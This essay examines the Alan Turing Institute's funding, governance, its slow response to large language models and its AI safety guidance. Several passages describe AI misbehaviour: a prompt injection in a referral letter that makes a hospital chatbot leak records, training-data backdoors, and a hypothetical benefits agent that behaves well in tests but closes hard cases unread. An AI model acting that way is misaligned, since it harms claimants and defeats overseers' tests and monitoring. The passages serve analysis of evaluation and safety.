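# The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's AI research establishment and frontier AI safety

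## The institutions and what they mean by AI safety

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Five universities and a public research council founded it in 2015. Its headquarters are at the British Library in London, and most of its income is public money. In 2023 the British government decided it needed people who could test the most capable AI systems for severe dangers. It set up a taskforce inside government to do this instead of giving the job to the Turing. The taskforce grew into the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

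Britain had a national AI institute but built its frontier AI safety capacity elsewhere. The reasons for this, and how the people who run British AI research at the Turing, in the universities and on the research councils regarded the subject, depend partly on who pays and directs whom, and partly on what people meant by "safety". British institutions have used the word for two rather different kinds of work.

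### A charity and its paymasters

The plan for the institute came out of enthusiasm for big data. In June 2013 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, wrote to him about an "Age of Algorithms" and urged the government to create a national centre to research algorithms and the uses of data science. George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced £42 million for its first five years in his March 2014 budget. Computer Weekly reported in 2015 that Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London had each contributed £5 million. The institute already had a research partnership with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, when it opened.

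The institute added AI to its remit in 2017 "as a result of a government recommendation", according to its own account in The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute* profile. Its legal purpose as a charity still does not mention AI. In its accounts for 2024–25, the Alan Turing Institute (2025) gives that purpose as education for the public benefit "in the fields of data sciences". Data science covers a good deal of AI, so the wording hardly restricts the institute's work, but it is a fair record of what the founders intended.

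The Turing is legally a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. The six members are the five founding universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public funder of research in those fields. People often speak of thirteen universities because eight more joined through partnership agreements in 2018: Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London (QMUL) and Southampton. QMUL described the newcomers as "willing to contribute financially", but they did not become legal members. A looser Turing University Network has existed since 2023. It gives any interested British university a way to work with the institute, according to the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *The Alan Turing Institute* page.

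The universities therefore own the Turing and contribute to it. They also benefit from it, since a quarter of the £58.1 million it spent in 2024–25 went to partner institutions as grants.

A board of trustees sets the charity's direction and recruits its chief executive. Each of the six members is entitled to one trustee, though the board makes the final choice of person. There must be at least as many independent trustees as members' trustees, and the chair, who is independent, has the casting vote. These rules do not reserve a seat for a minister.

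Ministers have influence over the Turing because most of its money comes from government. The institute took in £49.0 million in 2024–25, of which EPSRC awarded £20.3 million. That award included £17.8 million for the year's core grant, multi-year public funding for the institute itself rather than for single projects. Another £14.4 million came through a subsidiary that receives the income of the Turing's defence and security partnership. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists £24.16 million of the same total income as government grants and £12.94 million as government contracts, together about three-quarters of the total.

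The trustees could not hold out for long without the core grant. In March 2025 they had £11.1 million of free reserves, enough to cover a little over seven months of operating costs, which they put at £9.2 million for six months.

### From the minister to the trustees

EPSRC is one of seven research councils inside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research. UKRI is a public body with its own chief executive, and it presents its accounts to Parliament, most recently in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025). Until July 2026 its sponsoring ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that DSIT had begun to take a more active role in UKRI's work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. DSIT's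 *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, a press release of February 2026, put UKRI's direct spending on AI at £1.6 billion over four years, including work UKRI would do on DSIT's behalf.

That sum averages £400 million a year, compared with the Turing's core grant of £20 million for 2026–27. Any account of what the British research establishment thought worth funding therefore has to include the councils as well as the Turing.

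When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT, which had overseen both AISI and research funding, and split its AI responsibilities between two departments. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Research funding and AI regulation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The Cabinet Office did not name UKRI in its announcement, so DBIST is probably UKRI's sponsor, but this is unconfirmed. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* includes UKRI among the bodies facing a "fragmented reorganisation". UKRI still listed EPSRC among its councils in October 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and DBIST, which makes him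 the main link between AISI and the department that funds academic research.

A minister can tell UKRI what the government wants from the Turing in return for its funding, and UKRI and EPSRC can turn that into conditions on the institute's core grant. The minister cannot dismiss the chief executive or rewrite the strategy, and the trustees can refuse the conditions if they are prepared to lose the grant.

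When EPSRC reviewed the Alan Turing Institute before renewing its funding, the most important condition was that the institute change how it governed itself. In the review, which EPSRC (2024) published, the Turing's leadership reported that it had updated the institute's constitution "in line with the requirements of EPSRC" and the review panel. The new constitution dates from February 2024, and EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million over five years that spring. The institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) describes the change as a gain in autonomy, made with the consent of its founding universities. The universities therefore gave up some control, while EPSRC remained a member, the main funder and the reviewer.

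In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state at DSIT, called on the Turing to concentrate on defence, national security and sovereign capability, meaning technology that a state can build, inspect and keep running without another country's permission. The institute then closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. The terms of the core grant also provided for a review halfway through. The review panel asked for a single mission with resilience, security and defence at its core, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* (2026). By November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* had reported a finding of "positive progress". The narrowing was not only the work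 of ministers, since the Turing had already announced in its 2023 strategy that it would do fewer things.

AISI, which tests frontier AI, is part of the government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and Ian Hogarth chairs it. A minister who wants AISI to do something does not need to go through a council, a grant condition and a board of trustees, as with the Turing. That route is slow. Kyle made his call in July 2025, and UKRI wanted a plan for carrying out its review by September 2026, fourteen months later. The government may have gone elsewhere in 2023 because it wanted speed and direct control, or because the Turing lacked the people or the interest. It is impossible to tell from the legal structure which reason mattered more.

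### What each kind of safety work would test

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI safety is work on the severe harms these systems might cause. It covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon; misaligned goals, where a system pursues something its developers did not intend; and loss of human control, where people can no longer correct the system or switch it off. Responsible AI is work on fairness, transparency, accountability and how deployed AI systems affect people.

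Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and advises them whether to come in. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that can do many language tasks after learning to predict the next word in very large amounts of text.

A responsible-AI team would test the chatbot as this hospital uses it. They would describe the same chest pain to it as a man, as a woman and as someone who writes poor English, and compare the advice. They would find out whether patients know they are talking to a machine and where the hospital stores the conversations. They would watch whether nurses overrule the chatbot when it is wrong or slowly come to defer to it. They would also want to know in advance who would be accountable if a patient died.

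A frontier-safety team would be more interested in the model underneath. They would remove the hospital's instructions and test how far the model could guide a novice towards a dangerous pathogen, or whether it could break into a computer network. They would also look for signs that it behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. If the hospital lets the chatbot take actions such as booking beds or editing records, they would build a simulated hospital and test whether the chatbot exceeds its permissions or works around an order to stop.

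The two teams could easily reach opposite verdicts. A small, old model that gives worse advice to women would fail the first team's tests but give the second team little reason to worry. A fair chatbot could pass the first team's tests while running on a model that would be of real help to a poisoner. The remedies differ too. The hospital can end the unfair advice by switching off its chatbot, but thousands of other customers would still have access to a model with a dangerous capability.

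The two teams' concerns still overlap considerably. If someone hides an instruction in a referral letter telling the chatbot to send out other patients' records, and the chatbot obeys, that is both a breach of privacy in a working service and evidence that the developers cannot reliably control their model. Both teams need to know how often a model fails and why it gave a particular answer, and both need tests that an outsider can repeat. Some of the Turing's security research is relevant to both. Its Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre, set up in January 2023 and funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, worked with the American non-profit MITRE to publish guides on red teaming, which means simulating attacks on an AI system to find its weaknesses.

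Official labels are a poor guide to which kind of work is going on, so one has to look at the questions the researchers set themselves. In March 2025 the Turing had £0.6 million set aside for a "safe and ethical AI" programme, a title that could cover either kind of work. techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy* records that UKRI names "responsible AI" as one of six priority areas for its AI spending, and a project under that heading might conceivably deal with loss of control.

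In its annual report for 2023–24, the Alan Turing Institute listed the main hurdles for language models as environmental sustainability, data efficiency, reliability and trustworthiness. The last two could be read broadly enough to include frontier concerns, but the list does not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control, both of which the government was hiring people to study that year. The omission is suggestive but not conclusive, because annual reports are selective and this one elsewhere calls the misuse of AI a serious and growing threat to national security, citing deepfakes and cyber-attacks.

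### Engaging, ignoring, resisting

Judging the institutions fairly requires fixed criteria, because the charge that they "did not care about safety" is easy to make but hard to test.

An institution engages with frontier AI safety when it puts its own money or staff time into the subject, creates a research post for it, or publishes serious work on it. Engagement does not require agreement, so a philosophy department that works through the case for loss of control and finds it weak still counts. A hospital fairness audit does not count, however good it is, because the auditors would do the same work if frontier risks did not exist. Work that overlaps with frontier safety counts when the researchers design it with severe harms in mind, or when it clearly bears on those harms.

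An institution ignores severe harms from AI when it has the remit and an obvious occasion to address them, such as a national AI strategy or a funding call on AI safety, and leaves them out without giving a reason. Silence alone is not enough, because most institutions are silent about most things. An omission in 2016, when there were no chatbots like today's to point to, matters far less than the same omission in 2023.

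Resisting means using one's standing or money against the subject. The leaders of an institution might argue in public that the concern is misplaced or draws attention from harms already happening, or a funder might turn down work on it for that reason. Calling people resisters doesn't mean they were wrong, and some may have had the better argument. Unlike critics who only answer the argument, resisters want other people to stop funding the subject or giving it attention, though one person can do both in a single article.

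The institute's strategy, budget and official statements commit it to a position, but an open letter signed by a professor with a Turing fellowship does not. When the institute changes course after a letter from a minister, the change is good evidence of what the minister wanted. It is evidence of the institute's own view only if there are earlier signs that the institute intended the same thing.

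## Did the Turing Institute miss large language models?

In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the data scientist Martin Goodson published an essay titled "The Alan Turing Institute has failed to develop modern AI in the UK". It reached the front page of Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. On 13 June, Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, went further and called on the government to wind down the institute's work on AI.

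People who say the Turing missed large language models usually conflate three accusations: that it failed to build them, failed to see them coming, and failed to warn the government about them. One of these could be true and another false.

### Two critics with different remedies

Goodson is chief executive and chief scientist of the company Evolution AI. He wrote his essay for the Royal Statistical Society's Data Science and AI Section. In the section's *June Newsletter*, his colleagues described its subject as the lack of government support for Britain's open-source AI community, who publish models and code for anyone to use, so he was criticising the government as well as the Turing. He called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". Critics were still quoting this line two years later, as in *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025).

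Goodson (2023) presented his own plan that October in a talk to the European Commission. In *An AI for humanity*, he proposed a publicly funded project, modelled on the Human Genome Project, to stop the benefits of AI from ending up with a few technology companies. Goodson runs an AI company, which could profit from free, powerful models that it would otherwise have to rent from larger firms. But his job also put him in a good position to notice which models British developers were using and where they came from.

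Blair and Hague (2023) wrote in *A New National Purpose* that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge of international AI developments". They wanted the government to move the money for the institute's AI work to a new national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. The Turing would keep its research on digital twins, which are computer simulations of real things such as buildings and vehicles. They thought reforming the institute would not be enough because too many of the staff would have to change.

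Sentinel was to be a safety laboratory. Its staff would work out how to test, interpret and contain the most capable current models, and look for kinds of AI that people could understand and control more easily than language models. They would also estimate whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown. Blair and Hague wanted a technical expert in charge, perhaps the head of a leading company's laboratory. Sentinel was to be free from the usual bureaucracy and secure enough to stop dangerous models leaking. In five years it was to become the core of an international regulator. Times Higher Education led its report with a different aim, reducing Britain's reliance on Google DeepMind, the American-owned laboratory in London.

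The criticism of the Turing was therefore part of a proposal for its replacement. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), who wrote the report that the two politicians put their names to, gave the institute only a few sentences. They called its failure demonstrable but offered little evidence beyond saying that its latest strategy hardly mentioned language models and that other organisations had made progress on low budgets. Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* praised the "much-needed assessment" of bodies like the Turing, but the investor who wrote it had sat on a panel marking the report's publication.

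Goodson, Blair and Hague agreed that the Turing had failed, but their remedies conflicted. Goodson wanted powerful models to be available to everyone, while Blair and Hague wanted a laboratory secure enough to keep some models from the public. If the Turing had done what Goodson asked, it might well have alarmed anyone who shared the fears behind Sentinel.

### Exoskeletons, ships and old maps

In 2017, the year the Turing added AI to its remit, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design used in today's language models. In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which showed how capable models built on that design could be.

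The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021) covers the year in which GPT-3 appeared. In their introductions, the institute's chair and director discussed sea ice, solar panels, underground farms, digital twins and, above all, COVID-19. Turing researchers had made the NHS app more accurate, written algorithms to help people keep their distance on London's streets, and combined NHS datasets to answer clinical questions about the disease. Neither mentioned language models. It is hard to fault them for that year's priorities, because a national data science institute that ignored the pandemic would have deserved harsher criticism than Goodson's.

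The following year is more awkward, because none of the ten research highlights in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022) had a language model in its title, although GPT-3 was nearly two years old by March 2022. Adrian Smith, then the director, picked out three in his introduction: robotic exoskeletons that help people to walk, an algorithm to reduce the carbon footprint of shipping, and new tools for analysing images. These were useful projects. The shipping team expected its route-planning software to save about 5 per cent of the fuel burned by a fleet of 75 ships, and historians had used one of the imaging tools to find buildings and railways on more than 16,000 nineteenth-century maps.

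The institute also had people who knew about language. Its online safety team built a system that tracked abuse of Premier League footballers on Twitter, which requires software that sorts messages by meaning. But a team can build a good abuse detector without asking what happens when someone trains a general model on most of the text on the web.

Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, pointed out when he introduced the highlights that they were a selection. *The Alan Turing Institute 21/22*, a UKRI grant record, describes the institute as home to more than 500 researchers, some of whom must have been reading about GPT-3. The highlights are better evidence of what the leadership was proud of and what it thought its funders would like to see than of what those researchers were following.

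The institute also favoured short events. The Alan Turing Institute (2020) promoted its data study groups, in which an outside organisation presented a problem on the first day and a team of researchers presented a way forward on the fifth. A newer series of two-week events was for theorists, and its subjects included the theory of deep learning, the method behind language models. These events were a good way to start conversations between academics and companies, but a large language model needs months of work by one team on one machine, and the team has to stay together afterwards to study the model.

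The Turing had begun to turn to large language models by the end of 2022. That December the AI Council, the government's independent advisers on AI, recorded in a draft memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), that the Turing had been bringing together public and private partners through a Foundation Model programme. Foundation models are very large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and language models are the best-known kind. Maths4DL's *Exploring foundation models* announced a one-day symposium on the subject at the Turing for 14 December. Bayes Centre's *Exploring foundation models* gave 22 February 2023 for a Turing event with the same name and description, so the organisers probably postponed it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, and few institutes can organise a symposium in two weeks, so the Turing's interest almost certainly began before the publicity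 about ChatGPT.

Blair and Hague complained that the Turing's most recent strategy, the March 2023 *Turing 2.0* (Alan Turing Institute, 2023), made "little to no mention" of language models. In its annual report for 2022–23, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) explained that the strategy committed it to developing foundation models as "underpinning infrastructure" for its work on defence, health and the environment. The complaint was a little unfair if it rested only on a search for "LLM", but the institute's explanation partly supports it, because its leaders had come to see these models as tools for other projects when much of the technology industry was treating them as the main focus.

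The accusation that the Turing's leadership showed poor foresight is fair for roughly the two years after GPT-3, but not for the months just before ChatGPT.

### The price of a model

An obvious defence is that a public institute could not afford to build language models. The Turing's founding money from the government and the five universities came to £67 million over five years, or about £13 million a year. IT Pro's *Big data investments* welcomed the government's share as a step forward for "IT research", and it was a decent sum for that purpose. Blair and Hague put DeepMind's spending before it merged with Google's other AI researchers at about £1 billion a year, some 75 times the Turing's annual founding money.

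The cost of one training run is harder to establish. Blair and Hague put it at hundreds of millions of dollars for models such as OpenAI's, without citing a source. The run for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, probably cost an amount at the bottom of that range or below it. OpenAI "apparently lost $540m developing ChatGPT", according to the Royal Statistical Society Data Science and AI Section, but that loss would have to cover salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the service as well as any final training run.

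Blair and Hague also reported that the compute used to train leading models, meaning the amount of calculation, was doubling about every six months. GPT-3 came two years, or four doublings, before GPT-4, so it would have needed about a sixteenth of the compute. If GPT-4's training run cost between $100 million and $200 million, GPT-3's would have cost about $6 million to $12 million. This estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, because computing was more expensive in 2020 and a general trend is a poor guide to any one model.

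Even so, it shows a difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3 that the cost defence tends to obscure. The Turing's founding money, roughly $90 million over five years, would not have paid for GPT-4, but a training run on the scale of GPT-3 would have taken between a third and two-thirds of one year's money. The institute would also have had to hire engineers at something like industry salaries, collect the data, and pay for the smaller runs that fail before a large one succeeds. For a team with no experience, these could easily have cost more than the run itself. The Turing could perhaps have trained such a model by giving up most of its other work, much of which its partners were helping to pay for.

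The institute would also have had to decide while its future funding was uncertain. Its first five years of funding ended at about the time GPT-3 appeared, and EPSRC then made only a "short-term commitment" to keep its core activities going in their existing form, according to UKRI's grant record. Few directors would risk an institute on one expensive experiment without knowing its income three years ahead.

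BLOOM is the best test of whether a public body had to carry these costs alone. This open language model came out of BigScience, a collaboration that began in 2021 and was inspired by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its leading partners included Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and IDRIS, a French public computing centre. The researchers trained BLOOM on IDRIS's supercomputer. The Royal Statistical Society's section called BLOOM arguably "the first serious open source LLM".

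To get its model, France needed a public supercomputer, companies with engineers to spare, and someone to bring them together, but not an institute with DeepMind's budget. The Turing described bringing people together as its speciality. It had less computing power to offer, because Britain had only 1.3 per cent of the total capacity of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. The government was responsible for that shortage. Blair and Hague estimated that, under existing plans, the British state would have about as much compute in 2026 as OpenAI had needed for GPT-4 four years earlier, and would have to divide it among many uses.

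BLOOM shows that public money could help to produce a large model, but it is unclear whether such a model would have been good enough to matter. The AI Council judged in its December 2022 memo that open models lacked the advanced capabilities of the best models and would develop much more slowly. But a few months later, a leaked document from inside Google claimed that open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI.

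EleutherAI, a small open-source research group, makes the cost defence look even weaker. Blair and Hague cited it, along with Mila, Yoshua Bengio's publicly funded institute in Montreal, as proof that money was not the whole problem. Besides publishing its own models, EleutherAI wrote standard software for testing other people's. Hugging Face used four benchmarks from that software when it set up a public league table of open language models. Testing a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it. The Turing could have paid for this kind of work out of its ordinary budget in 2021, and as a national institute with an interest in trustworthy AI, it had good reason to do so.

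Blair and Hague were inconsistent about money, however. They used EleutherAI to show that a lack of funds did not excuse the Turing, but then gave DeepMind's £1 billion as the reference point for Sentinel. They also said that a laboratory with too little money to be "globally relevant" was not worth funding at all, which implies that the government should never have opened the Turing.

It also quickly became cheaper to start working on large language models. By June 2023 the Royal Statistical Society's section was directing readers to a way of adapting a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a single graphics chip. The Alan Turing Institute's accounts for 2024–25 include a case study on "leaner language models", a sensible niche for a body with its income.

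### A job description from another decade

The institute's leaders have mostly defended it by pointing to its origins. Jean Innes, who became chief executive in July 2023, argued in April 2025 that the Turing's founders had set it up for data science, so huge advances in AI had forced it to modernise, according to a press report in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. This defence is fair for the first two years but less convincing after 2017, when the institute had AI in its title and GPT-3 was still three years away.

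The Turing's funders were not asking for language models either, and they encouraged the institute to continue its existing work. UKRI's *Transforming Our World With AI* (2021), published nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, called for a national network of AI researchers, "convened by a central organisation building on the successes of The Alan Turing Institute". In the year GPT-3 came out, EPSRC gave a positive mid-term review to the institute's largely applied programme, AI for Science and Government.

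Alex Chalmers (2025) places the blame earlier, with the coalition government of 2010–15. He argues that ministers handed science policy to universities and research councils instead of investing in critical capabilities themselves. His argument suits anyone who wants ministers to have more control, but the evidence from UKRI supports part of it.

The way the Turing employed people made it harder to change direction. Sethu Vijayakumar, for example, was co-director of its AI programme in 2021–22 and also professor of robotics at Edinburgh, where the exoskeleton project was running. Such arrangements let the institute draw on excellent people without buying them out of their jobs, but those people kept their own laboratories, students and research interests. No one at the Turing could order the professors of thirteen universities to stop their own research and work on one model. This suited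 language models badly. As the AI Council explained in its memo, most AI research benefits from spreading capability around, but large language models need "a critical mass of resources and expertise" in one place.

This excuses the individuals more than the institution. The institute's members and funders chose its structure and could have paid for one full-time team within it. Its growing in-house staff of research software engineers might have been the start of such a team.

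Clever people elsewhere also missed the shift. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks did as much as anyone's to make language models possible, admitted in 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Goodson recalled in his Brussels talk that academics had for years published studies in which creative jobs seemed the safest from automation. Blair and Hague found the same gap in the AI strategies of Cambridge University and the British government as in the Turing's. They also conceded that language models might not be the route to general intelligence, and worried that private companies were concentrating on them too much.

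The annual reports suggest that the Turing's leaders were not yet debating large language models in 2020 and 2021. A national institute could reasonably have decided, after seeing GPT-3, that the approach would soon stop improving, and funded other work. That judgement would have been wrong, but some respected researchers shared it.

The Turing offered a further explanation in September 2023, in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into language models. It said that breakthroughs were hard to predict, partly because developers were not open about their research (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023). The claim about openness was true by then. Google, for example, had released few details of PaLM 2, its main language model that year. But in 2020 OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper that anyone could read.

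### What the government heard

The accusation about advice is the most serious and the hardest to settle. Blair and Hague claimed that the government's advisory channels had picked up neither the transformer nor its use in language models "until ChatGPT was headline news". In August 2025, UnHerd reported that researchers and former staff were still criticising the Turing in particular for failing to prepare the government for major technological developments, among other complaints.

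The AI Council's memo counts partly against this. In December 2022 its members told the government that Britain was behind on language models and needed its own capability to build and use them. They cited GPT-3 and five years of progress, but not ChatGPT. They also drew on the Turing's Foundation Model programme, which had learned that the country needed a large computing resource, research on how to build the models, and a doctoral training centre. In a later paper, written after the government created DSIT in February 2023, the members offered to help ministers respond faster to sudden changes in what AI could do. Four months after that, Blair and Hague recommended abolishing the Council.

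The memo is a draft, so it is good evidence of what the advisers thought but weak evidence of what any minister read. It also came late, two and a half years after GPT-3 became public and after the government had published its National AI Strategy in 2021. The Turing had claimed a "leading role" in carrying out that strategy. It also had access to policymakers. One of its researchers, Bertie Vidgen, advised the parliamentary committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, and the government accepted 66 of that committee's 127 recommendations.

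This evidence supports a milder version of the critics' accusation. The Turing and the government's other advisers spoke up about large language models just before the newspapers did, about two years after they first had good reason to.

### What safety research lost

The failure to build a model matters least for frontier AI safety. Researchers can test systems that others have trained, and Blair and Hague did not want Sentinel to advance capabilities. A British GPT-3 in 2021 might have done little for safety and added another developer to the race. But the country lost the engineers who would have learned by building it. Blair and Hague observed that the experience needed to build advanced AI sat mostly in private laboratories and "definitely not in the Whitehall system". Without that experience, a government has to rely on AI companies to tell it how dangerous their products are.

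Poor foresight did more harm, because the Turing could not recover the lost time. A student who began a doctorate on the behaviour of large models in 2020 would have been finishing in 2023 or 2024, when the government was looking for people to test them. If the institute had started even a small group after GPT-3 to write evaluations like those EleutherAI was writing, ministers could have turned to it in 2023, though they might still have preferred a team under their own control.

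The delay in advising the government mattered most, because only the government could set rules for the companies or pay for testing on a national scale. But earlier advice would have helped safety only if it had been about safety. The AI Council did warn in its memo that within two to five years people might use language models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and that hostile states were probably already using them for disinformation. It also raised bias and false information, but it did not discuss whether developers could lose control of their models. The Council worried mainly that Britain would depend on foreign companies, and it recommended a British model. If a minister had received the same memo in 2020 and followed all of it, Britain would have had a national language model but nobody responsible for checking whether it could be trusted.

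## The Turing's ethics and assurance work before and after ChatGPT

Three years before the AI Council wrote its memo, the Turing was advising civil servants on how to tell whether an AI system could be trusted. The institute set up a Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help governments use data and AI. In June 2019 the programme published a guide by the ethicist David Leslie with the word "safety" in its title, which became the government's official guidance for the public sector. Turing staff later worked on explanations of AI decisions, technical standards, online abuse and the training of AI auditors. Most of this was responsible AI, but some of it addressed questions close to those AISI now works on.

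### Safety for civil servants

Leslie (2019) wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* for the managers and technical staff of government AI projects. He treated safety as a combination of four properties. An accurate system gives the correct output often enough. A reliable one behaves "exactly as its designers intended and anticipated". A secure system keeps working and protects private information when under attack. A robust one copes with harsh conditions, which for Leslie included attacks, users' mistakes and a learning system that pursues its goal in a skewed way.

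He also explained how systems lose these properties. The world changes after training, so a model that was accurate last year makes more mistakes this year. An attacker can alter a few pixels in a picture and make the model mistake a panda for a gibbon. An attacker can also tamper with the training data to plant a "backdoor", so that the model works normally until it receives a particular input.

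Leslie's remedy was mostly a process in which a project team assesses the system's effects on people when it first defines the problem, again before launch, and at intervals once the system is running. The team publishes the assessment before launch and consults the public before reassessing the system. It keeps a factsheet on where the data came from and what anyone did to it. At each stage it also checks its work against the four safety properties and adds the result to a log. Leslie reasoned that nobody can hold a statistical model responsible for a decision, so people have to be able to answer for every step that led to it.

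He acknowledged that his guide was largely about supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and the finished model applies a fixed rule to new inputs. A team using such a model generally knows its purpose and what a correct answer would look like. This was a sensible assumption in June 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 was four months old and few departments were probably considering using a language model.

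### A benefits claim

Suppose a department trains a classifier on past claims for a disability benefit and uses it to recommend which new claims to approve. Leslie's method suits this case well. At the first assessment, the team would have to decide what the classifier should predict. If they made the obvious choice, whether an official approved the claim, and officials used to turn down people with mental illness too readily, the classifier would learn to treat those mistakes as correct decisions.

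The team would then have to choose a definition of fairness, which is harder than it sounds. Imagine two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 500 people entitled to the benefit in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups the classifier approves 80 per cent of the entitled claimants and 10 per cent of the others:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled claimants approved | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
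| Other claimants approved | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of all claimants approved | 45% | 24% |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 89% | 67% |

The classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups, which satisfies two of the fairness definitions Leslie listed. But it approves a larger share of the first group, and its approvals there are more often correct, so it fails two others. No useful classifier could satisfy all four definitions here, since even a perfect one would approve more of the first group. Leslie warned that such conflicts were unavoidable. He left the choice of definition to the team but told it to publish that choice in plain language, which at least lets claimants dispute it.

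The later assessments also matter because the classifier will make more mistakes if ministers change the rules or a recession brings in a different kind of claimant. The team should notice this when it compares the recommendations with the results of appeals. Leslie also wanted departments to train the officials who use such systems, because some people defer to a computer and others ignore it.

The main weakness is that the team assesses its own work. A department in a hurry to save money could complete every form and still launch a bad classifier, although the log would make it easier for an auditor to discover the problem afterwards.

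### An agent that behaves well in tests

Suppose the department replaces the classifier with an agent, a large language model that can use tools. It reads claimants' letters, searches their records, writes to them and closes cases. It follows the rules when its inputs look like a test, but in live use it closes difficult cases without reading the medical evidence, because its training favoured finishing tasks quickly.

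Leslie's definition of safety covers this failure, since the agent isn't doing what its designers intended. He also warned of a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward and might find a way of doing so that harms people. He recommended extensive simulations, continuous monitoring, more interpretable systems, and built-in ways for people to override the system or shut it down. Researchers who worry about loss of control would recognise all four measures, though Leslie gave them only a few lines in a long guide.

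His account of backdoors is also relevant, because a model with a backdoor also behaves normally until something triggers it. But he had in mind an attacker who tampers with the training data, and his remedy was to filter and manage that data carefully. An agent might learn to behave differently in tests without any attacker, and a department that rents its model from a technology company usually cannot inspect the training data.

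The method fails because test results may not be good evidence of how an agent behaves in live use. If a team runs 1,000 test cases and finds no failures, it can normally be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That calculation assumes that live cases resemble the tests. If the agent can tell them apart, the results are almost useless for predicting its live behaviour, and another 9,000 tests would only make the team more confident of a wrong answer. Simulations have the same defect unless they are realistic enough to fool the agent. Leslie gave no procedure for checking whether a system behaved differently under test. Monitoring might still catch the agent if officials reopen some of the closed cases and do not rely on the agent's own account of them.

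In the guide, Leslie told teams handling social or demographic data to avoid any model too complex for them to confirm that its inferences did not discriminate, and to choose a more transparent one. Taken literally, this advice would probably rule out language-model agents for benefits decisions, but it would not help anyone decide whether the developer should have released the model.

That requires testing the model apart from any one project. The AI Safety Institute planned to test whether advanced systems acting semi-autonomously online could copy themselves, deceive people or create AI models more capable than themselves. In May 2024 it published tests of five language models, and for some tasks it gave them tools such as the ability to run code. A benefits team following Leslie's process would have had no reason to run such tests.

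In 2021 the government's National AI Strategy made updating and expanding the guide a "key action", according to the Turing's *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024). The result was a series of eight workbooks, which the institute introduced in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The series' safety workbook, *AI Safety in Practice*, lists the core components of safety as reliability, performance, robustness and security. This is the 2019 list with "accuracy" changed to "performance". These terms are broad enough to apply to a chatbot, but they are poorly suited to describing the danger of a model that works exactly as intended and is very good at helping criminals.

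### Explanations, standards and a programme with the right name

In 2018 the government also asked the Turing and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, to produce guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. For this work, named Project ExplAIn, researchers consulted citizens' juries and industry, according to WiredGov. One question was whether people should receive the same information about decisions in criminal justice as in healthcare. In *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, the ICO's Hubbard (2019) argued that the explanation should depend on the setting.

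The two bodies published the guidance in May 2020. SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) pointed out that the guidance was not a statutory code, but the ICO intended to use it in developing its own method of auditing AI, which probably gave companies more reason to read it. When a classifier refuses someone a benefit, a good explanation shows which facts counted against the claim and therefore what to challenge. Explanations from a language model need more caution, because the model can close a case and write a fluent justification that has little to do with why it did so.

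The AI Standards Hub opened on 12 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Turing led it, with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory as partners. According to AIhub's *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (2022), the Hub was meant to help companies, regulators, charities and academics understand, use and develop standards, and it offered a database, training materials and forums. The government hoped it would give Britain more influence over global technical standards. The Hub's first theme was "trustworthy AI".

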